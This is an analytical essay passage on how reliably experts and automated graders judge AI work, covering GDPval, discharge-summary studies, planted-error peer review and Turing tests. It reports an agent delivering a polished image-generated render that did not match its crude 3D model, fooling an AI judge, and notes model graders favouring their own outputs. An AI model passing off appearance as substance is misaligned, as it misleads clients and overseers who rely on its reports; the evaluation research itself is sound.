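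In the 2025 paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues reported a top score of roughly 74% in a 2026 poster, also titled *GDPval*. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

These scores count ties as successes. If raters call a fifth of all pairs a tie, a model as good as the experts will score 60%, so the poster's "parity line" of 50% is too low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, shows wins alone by default. How ties are counted hardly matters for GPT-5.5, because the human product won only 15.1% of the comparisons. The model and the humans would be equal only if about 70% of the pairs were ties.

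The series is hard to continue after that. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, gives results for a variant called GDPval-AA v2, but as Elo ratings, which rank models by their results against one another. The largest GPT-5.6 model is rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 is rated 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, the newer model would win about 81% of their comparisons, but the ratings don't show how either model compares with a human. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score.

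OpenAI's economists still use the benchmark. In December they published *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), which compares GDPval gains with what business customers do. This is a modest test of validity, since people should use a model more in the fields where it has improved most. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation between the two as 0.34, across 19 kinds of department. With only 19 data points, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

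### What disagreement does to a score

The 71% agreement figure includes partial agreement as well as identical verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a judgment as 1 if the rater preferred the model, 0 if the rater preferred the human, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two raters' scores, so a tie against a win counts as half an agreement. Raters could have reached 71% by giving the same verdict 60% of the time, splitting between a tie and a winner 22% of the time, and choosing opposite winners 18% of the time.

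The figure also isn't corrected for chance. If there were no ties and the model won half the time, 71% agreement would give a kappa of 0.42. The paper argues that kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are less applicable because the scores are ordered, with a tie in the middle. This is a weak reason, because alpha and weighted kappa can both handle ordered scores.

Chance also affects comparisons between models. Raters agreed most about the weakest models, which the paper attributes to their work being easier to distinguish from an expert's and less likely to win. But when results are one-sided, raters often agree by chance. OpenAI's older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Two raters who independently chose at random, picking the human's work 87.5% of the time, would agree on about 78% of the pairs.

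The researchers also gave other experts a set of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, mainly to find out how serious its failures were. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work. Ordinary disagreement between experts predicts this result, so it isn't evidence that GPT-5's score was too low. The paper gives GPT-5 a win rate of 39%, which is 39 wins and 61 losses in every 100 comparisons, ignoring ties. A second set of raters would disagree with the first on 29 of them. If GPT-5's total number of wins stays the same, half of those 29 must be losses that turn into wins, which is 14.5 out of 61, or 24%. The same reasoning predicts that about 37% of GPT-5's wins would have turned into losses if the researchers had re-graded those too.

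How much does this noise distort a score? Assume that every pair has a better product, that each rater picks it with probability q, that their errors are independent, and that there are no ties. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives q ≈ 0.82. If the model's work is truly better in a share w of the pairs, raters will prefer it at a rate of

qw + (1 − q)(1 − w)

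For w = 20%, this is 0.82 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.8, or about 31%. A model that does worse than the expert on 80% of tasks therefore appears to do worse on only about 69%. In general, noise at this level moves the result about a third of the way toward 50%, so models look closer to the experts than they are, whether they are behind or ahead.

The calculation implies that no model could score below 18%, because raters would prefer its work that often by mistake. GPT-4o scored 12.5%, so unless ties were very common, raters must have judged its work more accurately than the average model's. This is plausible because glaring faults are easy to see. A single error rate for all models is therefore a rough approximation.

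Even a model that was better on every task would lose about 18% of its comparisons to rater error. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1%. The human experts may have done better work on some tasks, but this score can't show that they did. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that the benchmark has no upper limit because researchers can replace the human product with work by stronger models, as Elo ratings do in effect. Scores can then keep changing, but they measure progress relative to other models.

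Independence is the least secure of these assumptions. When two raters disagree, as they do on 29% of pairs, one of them must be wrong, so their average accuracy can't be above 85.5%. But there is no useful lower limit on their accuracy, because raters can make the same mistake. If most accountants prefer a handsome spreadsheet to a correct one, they will agree with each other and be wrong. And if groups of raters have different needs, there may be no single better product.

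### Two psychiatrists and 288 transcripts

Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, measured agreement in two different tasks. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method in which the therapist draws out a client's own reasons for changing a behaviour, such as drinking. The researchers, at a psychiatric hospital in Bengaluru, wanted to know how well models do it and whether experts can tell model outputs from human ones.

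The study used 96 short sessions written from training videos and remembered clients. One addiction psychiatrist rewrote the therapist's lines as well as she could. Models then produced their own versions of those lines, one at a time, while the client's words stayed the same. For the identification test, two other addiction psychiatrists read the human version of each session and versions by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its smaller open model, Gemma 3. They knew that two-thirds of the 288 transcripts involved AI.

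The psychiatrists' 576 guesses were right 56% of the time, about four points above chance. AI produced 67% of the transcripts, and the psychiatrists answered "AI" for about 56% of them. Someone who answers "AI" that often at random will be right about 52% of the time (0.56 × 0.67 + 0.44 × 0.33). The paper describes the psychiatrists' accuracy as below chance, which it puts at 67%, the score for answering "AI" every time. It also describes the models' responses as almost indistinguishable from human ones.

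It is simpler to compare how often they said "AI" about each source:

- Gemma 3: 60.3%
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 57.3%
- The human psychiatrist: 50.5%

The gap for the two models combined is 8.3 points, with a margin of error of about 8.6 points if all the judgments are independent. The raters might have had no skill, or enough for a gap of 17 points. Their accuracy on an equal mix of human and AI transcripts would have been about 54%, with a 90% interval from 50.5% to 57.8%. Because that interval extends above 55%, the result would fail an equivalence test with a margin of five points.

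The paper's other argument relies on d-prime, which measures the perceived difference between two sources in standard deviations. It was 0.17 for Gemini and 0.25 for Gemma, and Jha and colleagues treat values below 1 as a sign of near-indistinguishability. That threshold is far too generous, because a rater with a d-prime of 1 and no bias towards either answer would be right 69% of the time.

The two psychiatrists' kappa was 0.11, the same as for the doctors with the 100 letters. They agreed on roughly 56% of the transcripts, compared with about 51% expected by chance. Agreement would be low if both were guessing, but also if only one of them could tell the difference. With only two raters, the study provides little evidence about psychiatrists in general.

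The two raters' kappa of 0.11 is higher than their accuracy can explain. Independent raters with this little skill should have a kappa close to zero. Perhaps both took some feature, such as stiff phrasing, as a sign of AI when it wasn't one, which would make them agree slightly more without making them more accurate. The agreement could also be luck, since the p-value for the kappa is 0.07.

The finding that experts could barely tell the sources apart also applies only to the written sessions. The researchers had recordings of 34 real sessions, for which models also produced alternative lines. In those sessions, a typical line by the human therapist had 7 words, while Gemini's had 27 and Gemma's 45. The identification test did not include them, and anyone who knew about the difference in length could probably have told the sources apart.

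Experts agreed much more when they had a detailed rubric. An addiction psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist studied the standard scoring manual for motivational interviewing, practised on 20 examples, and discussed their disagreements over three rounds. They then scored 100 transcripts. Their empathy scores, from 1 to 5, were identical 71% of the time. The figure in GDPval was also 71%, but exact matches are less likely by chance on a five-point scale. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from the transcripts rather than the raters, was 0.90.

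Raw agreement was a poor guide to reliability in this study. The two raters agreed 86% of the time on how often the therapist gave information, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.55. For complex reflections, in which the therapist adds meaning to what the client said, they agreed 56% of the time and the correlation was 0.94. The correlation also depends on how much the transcripts vary. The study included 15 transcripts with a deliberately confrontational therapist, who is easy to score low, and this probably raised some of the correlations.

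Even scores this reliable may not be valid. The rubric rewards complex reflections, which made up at least 96% of the models' reflections in the real sessions but 39% of the human's. Gemini came first in 26 of the 34 sessions. Jha and colleagues warn that this result may be an artefact, since a simple "yeah" can be more natural and helpful than a complex reflection but receives no points.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

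Researchers often treat the rate at which experts agree with one another as the best that a model could achieve. GDPval has an automated grader, built on GPT-5, that predicts which product an expert would prefer. It agrees with human raters 66% of the time, which the paper describes as only 5% below the 71% agreement between experts. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses criteria written by 262 physicians. A model that applied these criteria agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

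The best defence of this standard is that we also apply it to people. A hospital doesn't dismiss two radiologists because they read a scan differently. Where quality is whatever competent professionals think it is, as with the tone of a condolence letter, there is no further fact to get right. If a grader agrees with each expert as often as a colleague would, and about the same kinds of cases, an organisation could add it to the panel without changing the verdicts much.

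But where there is a right answer, the agreement between two experts is not a ceiling, because both of them make mistakes. With the same assumptions as before, if a judge has accuracy g and an expert has accuracy q, their agreement b follows from

2b − 1 = (2g − 1)(2q − 1)

| Judge | Accuracy | Agreement with one expert |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval's automated grader | 75% | 66% |
| Another expert | 82% | 71% |
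| Majority vote of three experts | 92% | 77% |
| A perfect judge | 100% | 82% |

A grader that matches the experts' 71% agreement rate still has as much room to improve as a single expert does. The table also shows that the automated grader is five points below the experts in agreement, which corresponds to seven points in accuracy, so it makes about 40% more mistakes than an expert. Experts can improve on their own agreement rate by voting, as long as they make different mistakes. Running the same grader three times helps much less if it makes the same mistake each time.

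A grader with no ability can also exceed human agreement. The two doctors agreed on 84 of the 100 letters, but a program that approves every letter would agree with each of them on 90. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero. A claim to have matched human agreement therefore needs this correction.

An average agreement rate can also hide where a grader goes wrong. GDPval's automated grader agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models favour their own responses. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from the calculation because the grader often couldn't handle them. A grader that favoured some models' work would not be a fair substitute for a human expert, even if its average agreement with experts were high.

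The comparison is even less informative when raters split into camps with fixed preferences. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a short report and 40% always prefer a long one. Two raters picked at random agree 52% of the time, but a grader that always prefers the short report agrees with a randomly picked rater 60% of the time. By the usual standard, the grader has surpassed human agreement by always siding with the majority against the same 40% of raters.

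An ordinary expert might win less than half of the blind comparisons in GDPval. The human product comes with the task, and its writer knew exactly what the request meant, so a colleague who had only the written request might well do worse. People sometimes overlook this when they apply the ceiling argument to the work itself. They reason that a model at 50% has done as well as an expert could, because two equally good experts would each win half of their comparisons. To find out how often an ordinary expert would win, researchers would need to have a second professional do the same tasks and enter that work in the same comparisons.

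## Looking as good and being correct

Experts can prefer one of two outputs even when it contains more mistakes. A doctor can judge in a minute or two whether a medical summary reads well. Checking whether it is correct takes longer, because the doctor has to compare each statement with the patient's notes and search the notes for anything important that the summary leaves out.

### Discharge summaries

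When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of the stay for whoever takes over the patient's care. For *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2024), Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of this summary for 100 randomly chosen patients who had stayed three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The model worked from notes staff had made before discharge. Twenty-two physicians then compared its narratives with the original ones, without knowing which was which. *JAMA Internal Medicine* published the study in 2025.

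Four physicians rated each pair. Two were hospitalists, who specialise in treating inpatients, and two worked in primary care or nursing facilities, which receive many of these summaries. All four scored the quality of both narratives from 1 to 5 and said which they preferred. The hospitalists also compared both narratives with the full notes, listed every error they found, and scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. Another reviewer merged duplicate errors.

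The model's narratives scored 3.67 for overall quality and the physicians' scored 3.77, and there was no significant difference in preference. This is not just a case of a study too small to find anything. If the two sets of scores are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 points in the model's favour to 0.22 in the physicians', so the result would have met an equivalence margin of a quarter of a point. But the model made 60% more errors:

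| Errors per summary | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations (invented details) | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

Omissions make up about four-fifths of the gap. The difference in hallucinations could easily be due to chance, and the physicians' figure may be too high because a doctor can remember something nobody wrote in the notes, which the hospitalists would have had to count as invented.

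The model's errors were on average about as harmful as the physicians' (1.35 and 1.34), but the model made more of them. Multiplying the number of errors by their average harm gives about 390 points for the model's 100 narratives and 240 for the physicians'. When the hospitalists scored each narrative as a whole, they gave the model 0.84 and the physicians 0.36. Both scores are below 1, the level for temporary distress or inconvenience. Only one narrative, written by the model, scored 4 or more, which means a potential for permanent harm.

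The raters found the model's narratives more concise and more coherent, and they may have given equal overall scores because they thought this made up for a few mostly minor errors. Overlooked mistakes are probably not the whole explanation, since half of the scores came from the hospitalists who had just listed the errors. Weighing concision and coherence against errors is a reasonable way to judge which text is more useful, but it means that texts with equal overall scores can have different numbers of errors.

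The raters did notice the omissions when asked specifically about comprehensiveness. They gave the model 3.72 and the physicians 4.13, a clear difference in the same direction as the error count.

### Rating correctness without the record

A newer and larger study found a similar pattern, but its raters could not check the facts. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments of a Dutch hospital. The AI summaries came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was part of the hospital's record system. Two clinicians from a pool of eight read each pair blind and scored both summaries from 1 to 5 on completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the AI and the physician summaries.

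The totals were equal partly because of how the researchers calculated them. The physicians' median score was half a point higher for completeness, and the model's was half a point higher for conciseness. Adding the scores together lets a shorter text make up for a missing treatment plan. The model's summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' averaged 204. The clinicians gave 20 of the model's summaries a 1 or 2 for completeness, and half of those lacked the clinical course, which is the main thing a discharge summary should describe.

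Correctness scores were almost identical, and the clinicians reported no hallucinations. But they couldn't see the patients' full records. They could notice a statement that made no medical sense or contradicted the other summary, but not a plausible mistake such as the wrong date for a scan. At the rate in the UCSF study, 292 summaries would have contained about 67 hallucinations. GPT-4o may well hallucinate less, especially in such short texts. But physicians found hallucinations in 2 of 100 clinical summaries by a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues, listed in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*. At that rate, about six of the Dutch summaries would have contained hallucinations.

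The clinicians also agreed closely about the correctness of the model's summaries. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.93, higher than for completeness or conciseness. This is an example of reliability without validity, since two people who can't check a text will both tend to give it full marks.

Responses did differ between the two sources when the researchers asked, "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?" At least one of the two clinicians said no to 43 of the model's summaries, but to only 13 of the physicians'. Mehri and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have recognised the model's style and trusted it less for that reason. They may also have been reacting to what was missing, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

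Raters sometimes score models higher than human experts for accuracy. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, blinded raters gave the model's one-line summaries 4.18 for accuracy and the physicians' 3.40. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* tested software that listens to appointments and writes the notes. The software's notes scored slightly lower than clinicians' for accuracy but higher overall, at 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6, mostly because they were more thorough and better organised. The accuracy gap totals only three points across 18 pairs of notes, so it could easily be chance.

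### Style is easier to copy than knowledge

Checking a summary against the notes takes much longer than reading it. Williams and colleagues excluded stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes, or roughly 23,000 words, but the notes for a stay just under that limit would still take about an hour and a half to read. A rater without the time or the notes has to rely on signs of quality such as fluent writing, a clear layout and a confident tone. These are often good signs in human work, because a doctor who writes a careful, well-organised summary has probably read the notes carefully. The connection between good presentation and careful reading can be much weaker for a language model.

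In 2023, some developers thought they could cheaply match ChatGPT by training smaller open models on its answers. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained several such models and asked about 70 crowd workers to compare their answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

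The imitation models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, a model also used one 13% of the time before this training and 81% afterwards. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But on a standard test of factual questions, the larger of two models dropped from a score of 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, an imitation model gave a completely wrong answer with the same layout as ChatGPT's, including an overview, a list of differences and a summary.

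The study is limited as evidence about experts because the crowd workers had no special knowledge. The factual test also used different questions from the ones they had rated, so apart from a few examples, the study doesn't directly show people approving of wrong answers. The researchers also removed all coding prompts because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, which left out a kind of work where mistakes are easy to prove.

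Training on ChatGPT's answers did improve factual accuracy when the questions were short and factual. With 6,000 such questions and answers, the same model's score rose from 20 to 27. Training on general conversations had instead taught the model to sound knowledgeable about everything without teaching it the facts.

Experts have since tested much stronger models, and the balance of errors looks different, at least in medical summaries. GPT-4 Turbo invented details about as often as the UCSF physicians did but omitted twice as much. Grolleau and colleagues found omissions in 25 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 100 summaries and hallucinations in two. A reader who knows the subject may recognise a false statement but often won't notice that one is missing, so an overall impression becomes less useful for finding errors.

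### How many errors do reviewers find?

Experts also miss many errors they could find by reading the text alone. Medical journals have tested this by sending papers with planted errors to peer reviewers, the experts who advise editors on whether to publish. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote up a fictitious trial of the heart drug propranolol as a migraine treatment, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. Reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* found about a third of the major errors, and 68% missed that the results did not support the conclusions. The 15 reviewers who recommended accepting the paper found 17% of the major errors.

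In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of them after the first paper made little difference. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes another trial, in which 221 reviewers found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none.

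These numbers probably understate the faults the reviewers noticed, since a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to list the rest. But a rater in a blind comparison can also stop as soon as one text seems better.

Missing two-thirds of the errors would make a blind comparison much less sensitive. Suppose a model's summary always contains three errors and a physician's always contains two, which is close to the UCSF averages, and a rater has a one in three chance of spotting each. The rater will then find:

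- more errors in the model's summary 43% of the time
- the same number in both 35% of the time
- fewer errors in the model's summary 21% of the time

Suppose raters choose the summary in which they found fewer errors, and pick at random when the numbers are equal. They will prefer the physician's summary only 61% of the time, even though it always has fewer errors. By the formula given earlier, a panel would need about 165 independent judgments to reliably detect that preference.

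AI reviewers can help, but they have trouble with omissions too. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested them on planted errors. The first set was so easy that the models found nearly all of the errors. The final set had 100 harder ones in ten psychology papers, some of them made by deleting information. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best and caught 71, the worst system caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers published only the results that worked.

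The 71% and the human reviewers' one-third do not show that GPT-5.5 is twice as good, because the errors were different and no humans reviewed Litvak's papers. GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on the ten papers, and apart from those that identified the errors, nobody checked how many were justified. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found large differences between systems on astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Three of the stronger systems found 57–73% of the subtlest planted errors, while the weakest found fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones.

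### An attractive picture of a bad model

Some faults are visible only in the files behind a finished product. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) gives an example from the Remote Labor Index. In this test, AI agents do real freelance projects and people judge whether a client would accept the results. One client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a new floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. A designer normally builds a 3D model of the room to scale and uses software to calculate the images, called renders, from it.

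GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive render and a 3D model, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen, with no surface textures. An image generator had made the render, so it wasn't a picture of that model. The bath in the picture might not have fit in the room, and a client who wanted to move a wall or order tiles would have had to start again. Even an excellent architect who saw only the render might not have known any of this.

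The center had also built an automated judge, an AI agent that was supposed to open the files and inspect them as a client would. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and the humans 8.3%.

According to the center, the judge failed because inspecting such work takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the fake render, a judge has to open the 3D project in professional software and examine its geometry, and current agents are still bad at using such software. The center gives the bathroom project as an example but doesn't report the judge's verdict on it.

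The way the researchers calibrated the judge may have made the problem worse. They adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about 3% of the projects by four older models, the same share that the humans accepted. The judge could have matched that share while accepting entirely different projects. It could also have relied on appearance without anyone noticing, as long as the older models' bad work usually looked bad. Once newer models produced bad work that looked good, the judge accepted much more of it at the same threshold.

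At least about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted were ones that the humans had rejected. It agreed with the humans on at most about 88% of GPT-5.5's projects. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them on almost 94%.

The judge was better at comparing models, and its ranking closely matched the human one. The center therefore considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress, but not for deciding how much of the work a model can do.

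### When the impression is the standard

If the intended readers find a summary clear, it is clear, and there is no further fact to check. The same is true of the tone of a condolence letter. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models acquired ChatGPT's tone, so a company that wanted only a friendlier style would have got it.

This applies only if the raters are the intended readers or can speak for them. In the UCSF study, doctors from primary care and nursing facilities found the model's narratives more concise. They are among the people who receive such summaries, so their opinion should count for a lot. The Swedish clinicians who rated a chatbot's advice for empathy were in a weaker position, because the person who most needed to feel understood was the reader who had written to the newspaper, and the clinicians could only predict that reader's reaction.

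The distinction between looking as good and being correct applies to particular qualities of a document, not to the document as a whole. A condolence letter can have a perfect tone and the wrong name for the person who died. A legal brief may persuade every lawyer on a panel and still cite a case that doesn't exist. A useful test is whether a fact outside the text could make the expert withdraw the judgment. An editor who likes the rhythm of a paragraph won't change their mind after reading the source files. A cardiologist who called a discharge summary excellent would immediately withdraw that judgment on learning that it left out the patient's blood thinner.

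## Reading finished work and questioning the source

A doctor who suspects that a discharge summary leaves out a blood thinner can search the patient's notes or ask whoever wrote the summary. Raters in most blind studies can't ask questions or choose the cases, but the interrogator in Turing's test chose the questions and could follow up on any answer. Adversarial probing means choosing inputs or follow-up questions to expose a difference or a fault. It can reveal in one step what a random sample would almost never show.

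Suppose a model writes dosing instructions exactly as a hospital's pharmacist would, except that it reads every patient's weight as kilograms. One referral in 1,000 gives the weight in pounds, and for those the model prescribes more than twice the right dose. Raters who read 100 randomly chosen instructions have about a 90% chance of seeing no such case. Over ordinary referrals, the total variation distance between the two sources is at most 0.001, so even a perfect rater could identify the source of a random instruction at most 50.05% of the time. An interrogator who suspects a problem with units can submit one referral in pounds. For that input the distance is 1, so a single answer is enough to identify the source.

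The advantage depends on knowing which quirks to test for. If there were 1,000 equally plausible quirks and each question tested one, an interrogator would need about 500 questions on average to find the right one, while someone reading random referrals would need to read about 1,000.

Questioning also lets people test an ability they lack themselves. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares Turing's game to a procedure from computer science in which a verifier checks a claim by asking questions with a random element. For example, a colleague might claim to be able to tell two teas apart when nobody else can. Tasting notes would prove little, because anyone can make them up. A better test is to choose one of the teas by coin flip, pour it where the colleague can't see, and ask which it is. A bluffer has a one in two chance of being right once, but only about a one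 in a thousand chance of being right ten times in a row.

Random questions can show roughly how much a source can do in general. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random to find out how much of a board is red. A source that can answer only half of all possible questions has less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting more than 75 out of 100 randomly chosen ones right. But a source that can answer most questions can still fail on a few narrow kinds, and random questions seldom include those.

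### Dennett's argument for a short test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in the 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?" that even a short conversation is a severe test if the interrogator may ask about anything. Dennett compared it to a private test for great cities, in which a visitor on a randomly chosen day must be able to hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles, a French fish dish, for lunch. A city that has all of these will almost certainly have thousands of other attractions that the visitor never checked, even though the items on the list aren't what makes it great.

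The same reasoning applies to conversation. An interrogator can combine subjects in any way, so nobody can prepare an answer to every possible question. The only practical way to do well is to have the broad knowledge and abilities that the questions draw on. A source that answers a few unexpected questions well would therefore probably answer many others well.

Dennett saw that a town that knew the list could cheat by hiring some musicians and a cook and renting a cheap Rembrandt. The argument therefore requires questions that are hard to predict and an interrogator who asks good ones. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a summary of the essay for an AI mailing list, reports Dennett's conclusion that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used", but that weakened versions are everywhere.

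The organisers of the first Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition that began in 1991, limited each program to a single topic. Even so, the programs were so poor that judges hardly needed skilled questioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that fairly unsubtle questions easily exposed every program entered over a decade of the competition.

### What interrogators ask

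Language models are much harder to identify. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report the full results of the experiment in which people usually judged GPT-4.5 to be the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as the interrogator and as the human witness, the person competing with the AI to seem human. They played 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. A typical conversation had eight messages, so the interrogator asked each witness about four questions.

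The researchers told some of the models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them background such as recent news. Others also got a persona prompt describing a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study also included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. The table shows how often interrogators picked each AI as the human, including in a later version with a 15-minute limit.

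| AI witness | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

The persona prompt doubled the rate at which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human, so the result applies only to GPT-4.5 with that prompt. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, partly because some people thought an AI would never be so rude.

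Few interrogators used the freedom that Dennett's argument depends on. They made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about opinions, emotions or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about experiences such as falling in love. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to override a model's instructions. They seldom did either, and Jones and Bergen note that those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

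The undergraduates were harder to fool than the online workers. They picked LLaMa with the persona as the human 45% of the time, compared with 65% for the online workers. They asked more logic and maths questions, and they could ask another student about slang or places to eat on campus. But they did better with almost every strategy, so their choice of questions probably isn't the whole explanation.

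More time did not help. In the 15-minute version, 205 online workers played 396 games and exchanged nearly three times as many messages. They correctly identified the human in 44% of the games against LLaMa. If the games are independent, the upper end of the 90% interval is about 51%, which rules out much skill at this task. But the participants were still ordinary people with no training. Jones and Bergen suggest trying conversations of an hour or more, experts in AI or psychology, and practice with feedback.

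### Getting an answer and noticing what it reveals

The interrogators' questions may have drawn out evidence that the interrogators then missed. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could tell which witness was human in 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. The interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right in 89.4% when it read only the witnesses' messages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9%.

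GPTZero's accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.54 between the human and AI messages, by the earlier formula for seeing one output from each source side by side. The interrogators had drawn out plenty of evidence but failed to recognise it. Hager and colleagues warn that the best detectors are newer than the models they were judging and may have seen similar output in training. The transcripts may also contain more clues than ordinary chats, since many interrogators were trying to catch a machine.

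The detectors also made mistakes. GPTZero correctly classified ELIZA, whose writing is nothing like a language model's, only 59% of the time, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so every time.

In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), the psychologist Robert French argued that no computer without human experience of the world could pass a rigorous test, because an interrogator could ask questions that depend on associations built up over a lifetime, such as how well a nonsense word would suit a breakfast cereal. A large study described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* included a word-association test. Simple software trained to tell the two kinds of answer apart recognised machine answers 91% of the time, so the answers did differ, as French argued. Human judges couldn't see the difference and recognised machine answers 47% of the time.

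### Knowing the subject and knowing the models

Some people are very good at recognising AI text just by reading it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first gave five people 60 articles, half of them from GPT-4o, and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Four of the five rarely or never used language models for writing. They labelled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI, although they were confident in their answers. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with experience like the fifth person's, and together these five experienced users judged 300 articles by several models.

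Individually, the five were right between 79% and 96% of the time, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article. If their mistakes were independent, their individual error rates would predict one or two wrong majority verdicts, so they seem to have made different mistakes. One noticed that AI articles kept quoting people with the same few names (nearly two-thirds of GPT-4o's articles had an Emily or a Sarah), while others paid more attention to grammar, flow or whether quotations sounded natural.

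The researchers used the last 60 articles to test a version of Dennett's town that knows the list. They paid the five to describe their clues, compiled a guidebook and had OpenAI's o1-Pro write articles that avoided those clues. The majority verdict was still right on all 60, but one of the five failed to recognise a single AI article. This person had taken slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used plenty of both.

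Five people are too few to show how common this skill is among frequent users. Jones and Bergen also found no consistent link between chatbot use and accuracy. But frequent chatbot use doesn't necessarily involve editing chatbot prose. Their interrogators also saw messages of at most 300 characters from models imitating a slangy teenager, while the five people in the other study had whole articles to read.

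Knowing a subject well doesn't seem to teach people to recognise AI writing. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance at recognising AI-written abstracts. The doctoral students in the game theory study did slightly worse than the undergraduates. A cardiologist knows which drugs a summary must mention but could easily miss the phrases a model overuses. Someone who edits AI text all day knows those phrases but could easily overlook a missing drug.

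When a study reports that experts couldn't tell AI outputs from human ones, it usually means experts in the subject. Their results are weak evidence about whether people who know how models write could tell the difference. Researchers running an identification test should recruit some of those people too, and report their results separately. They need subject experts to compare quality, because recognising adjectives that chatbots overuse doesn't help anyone check whether a dose is correct.

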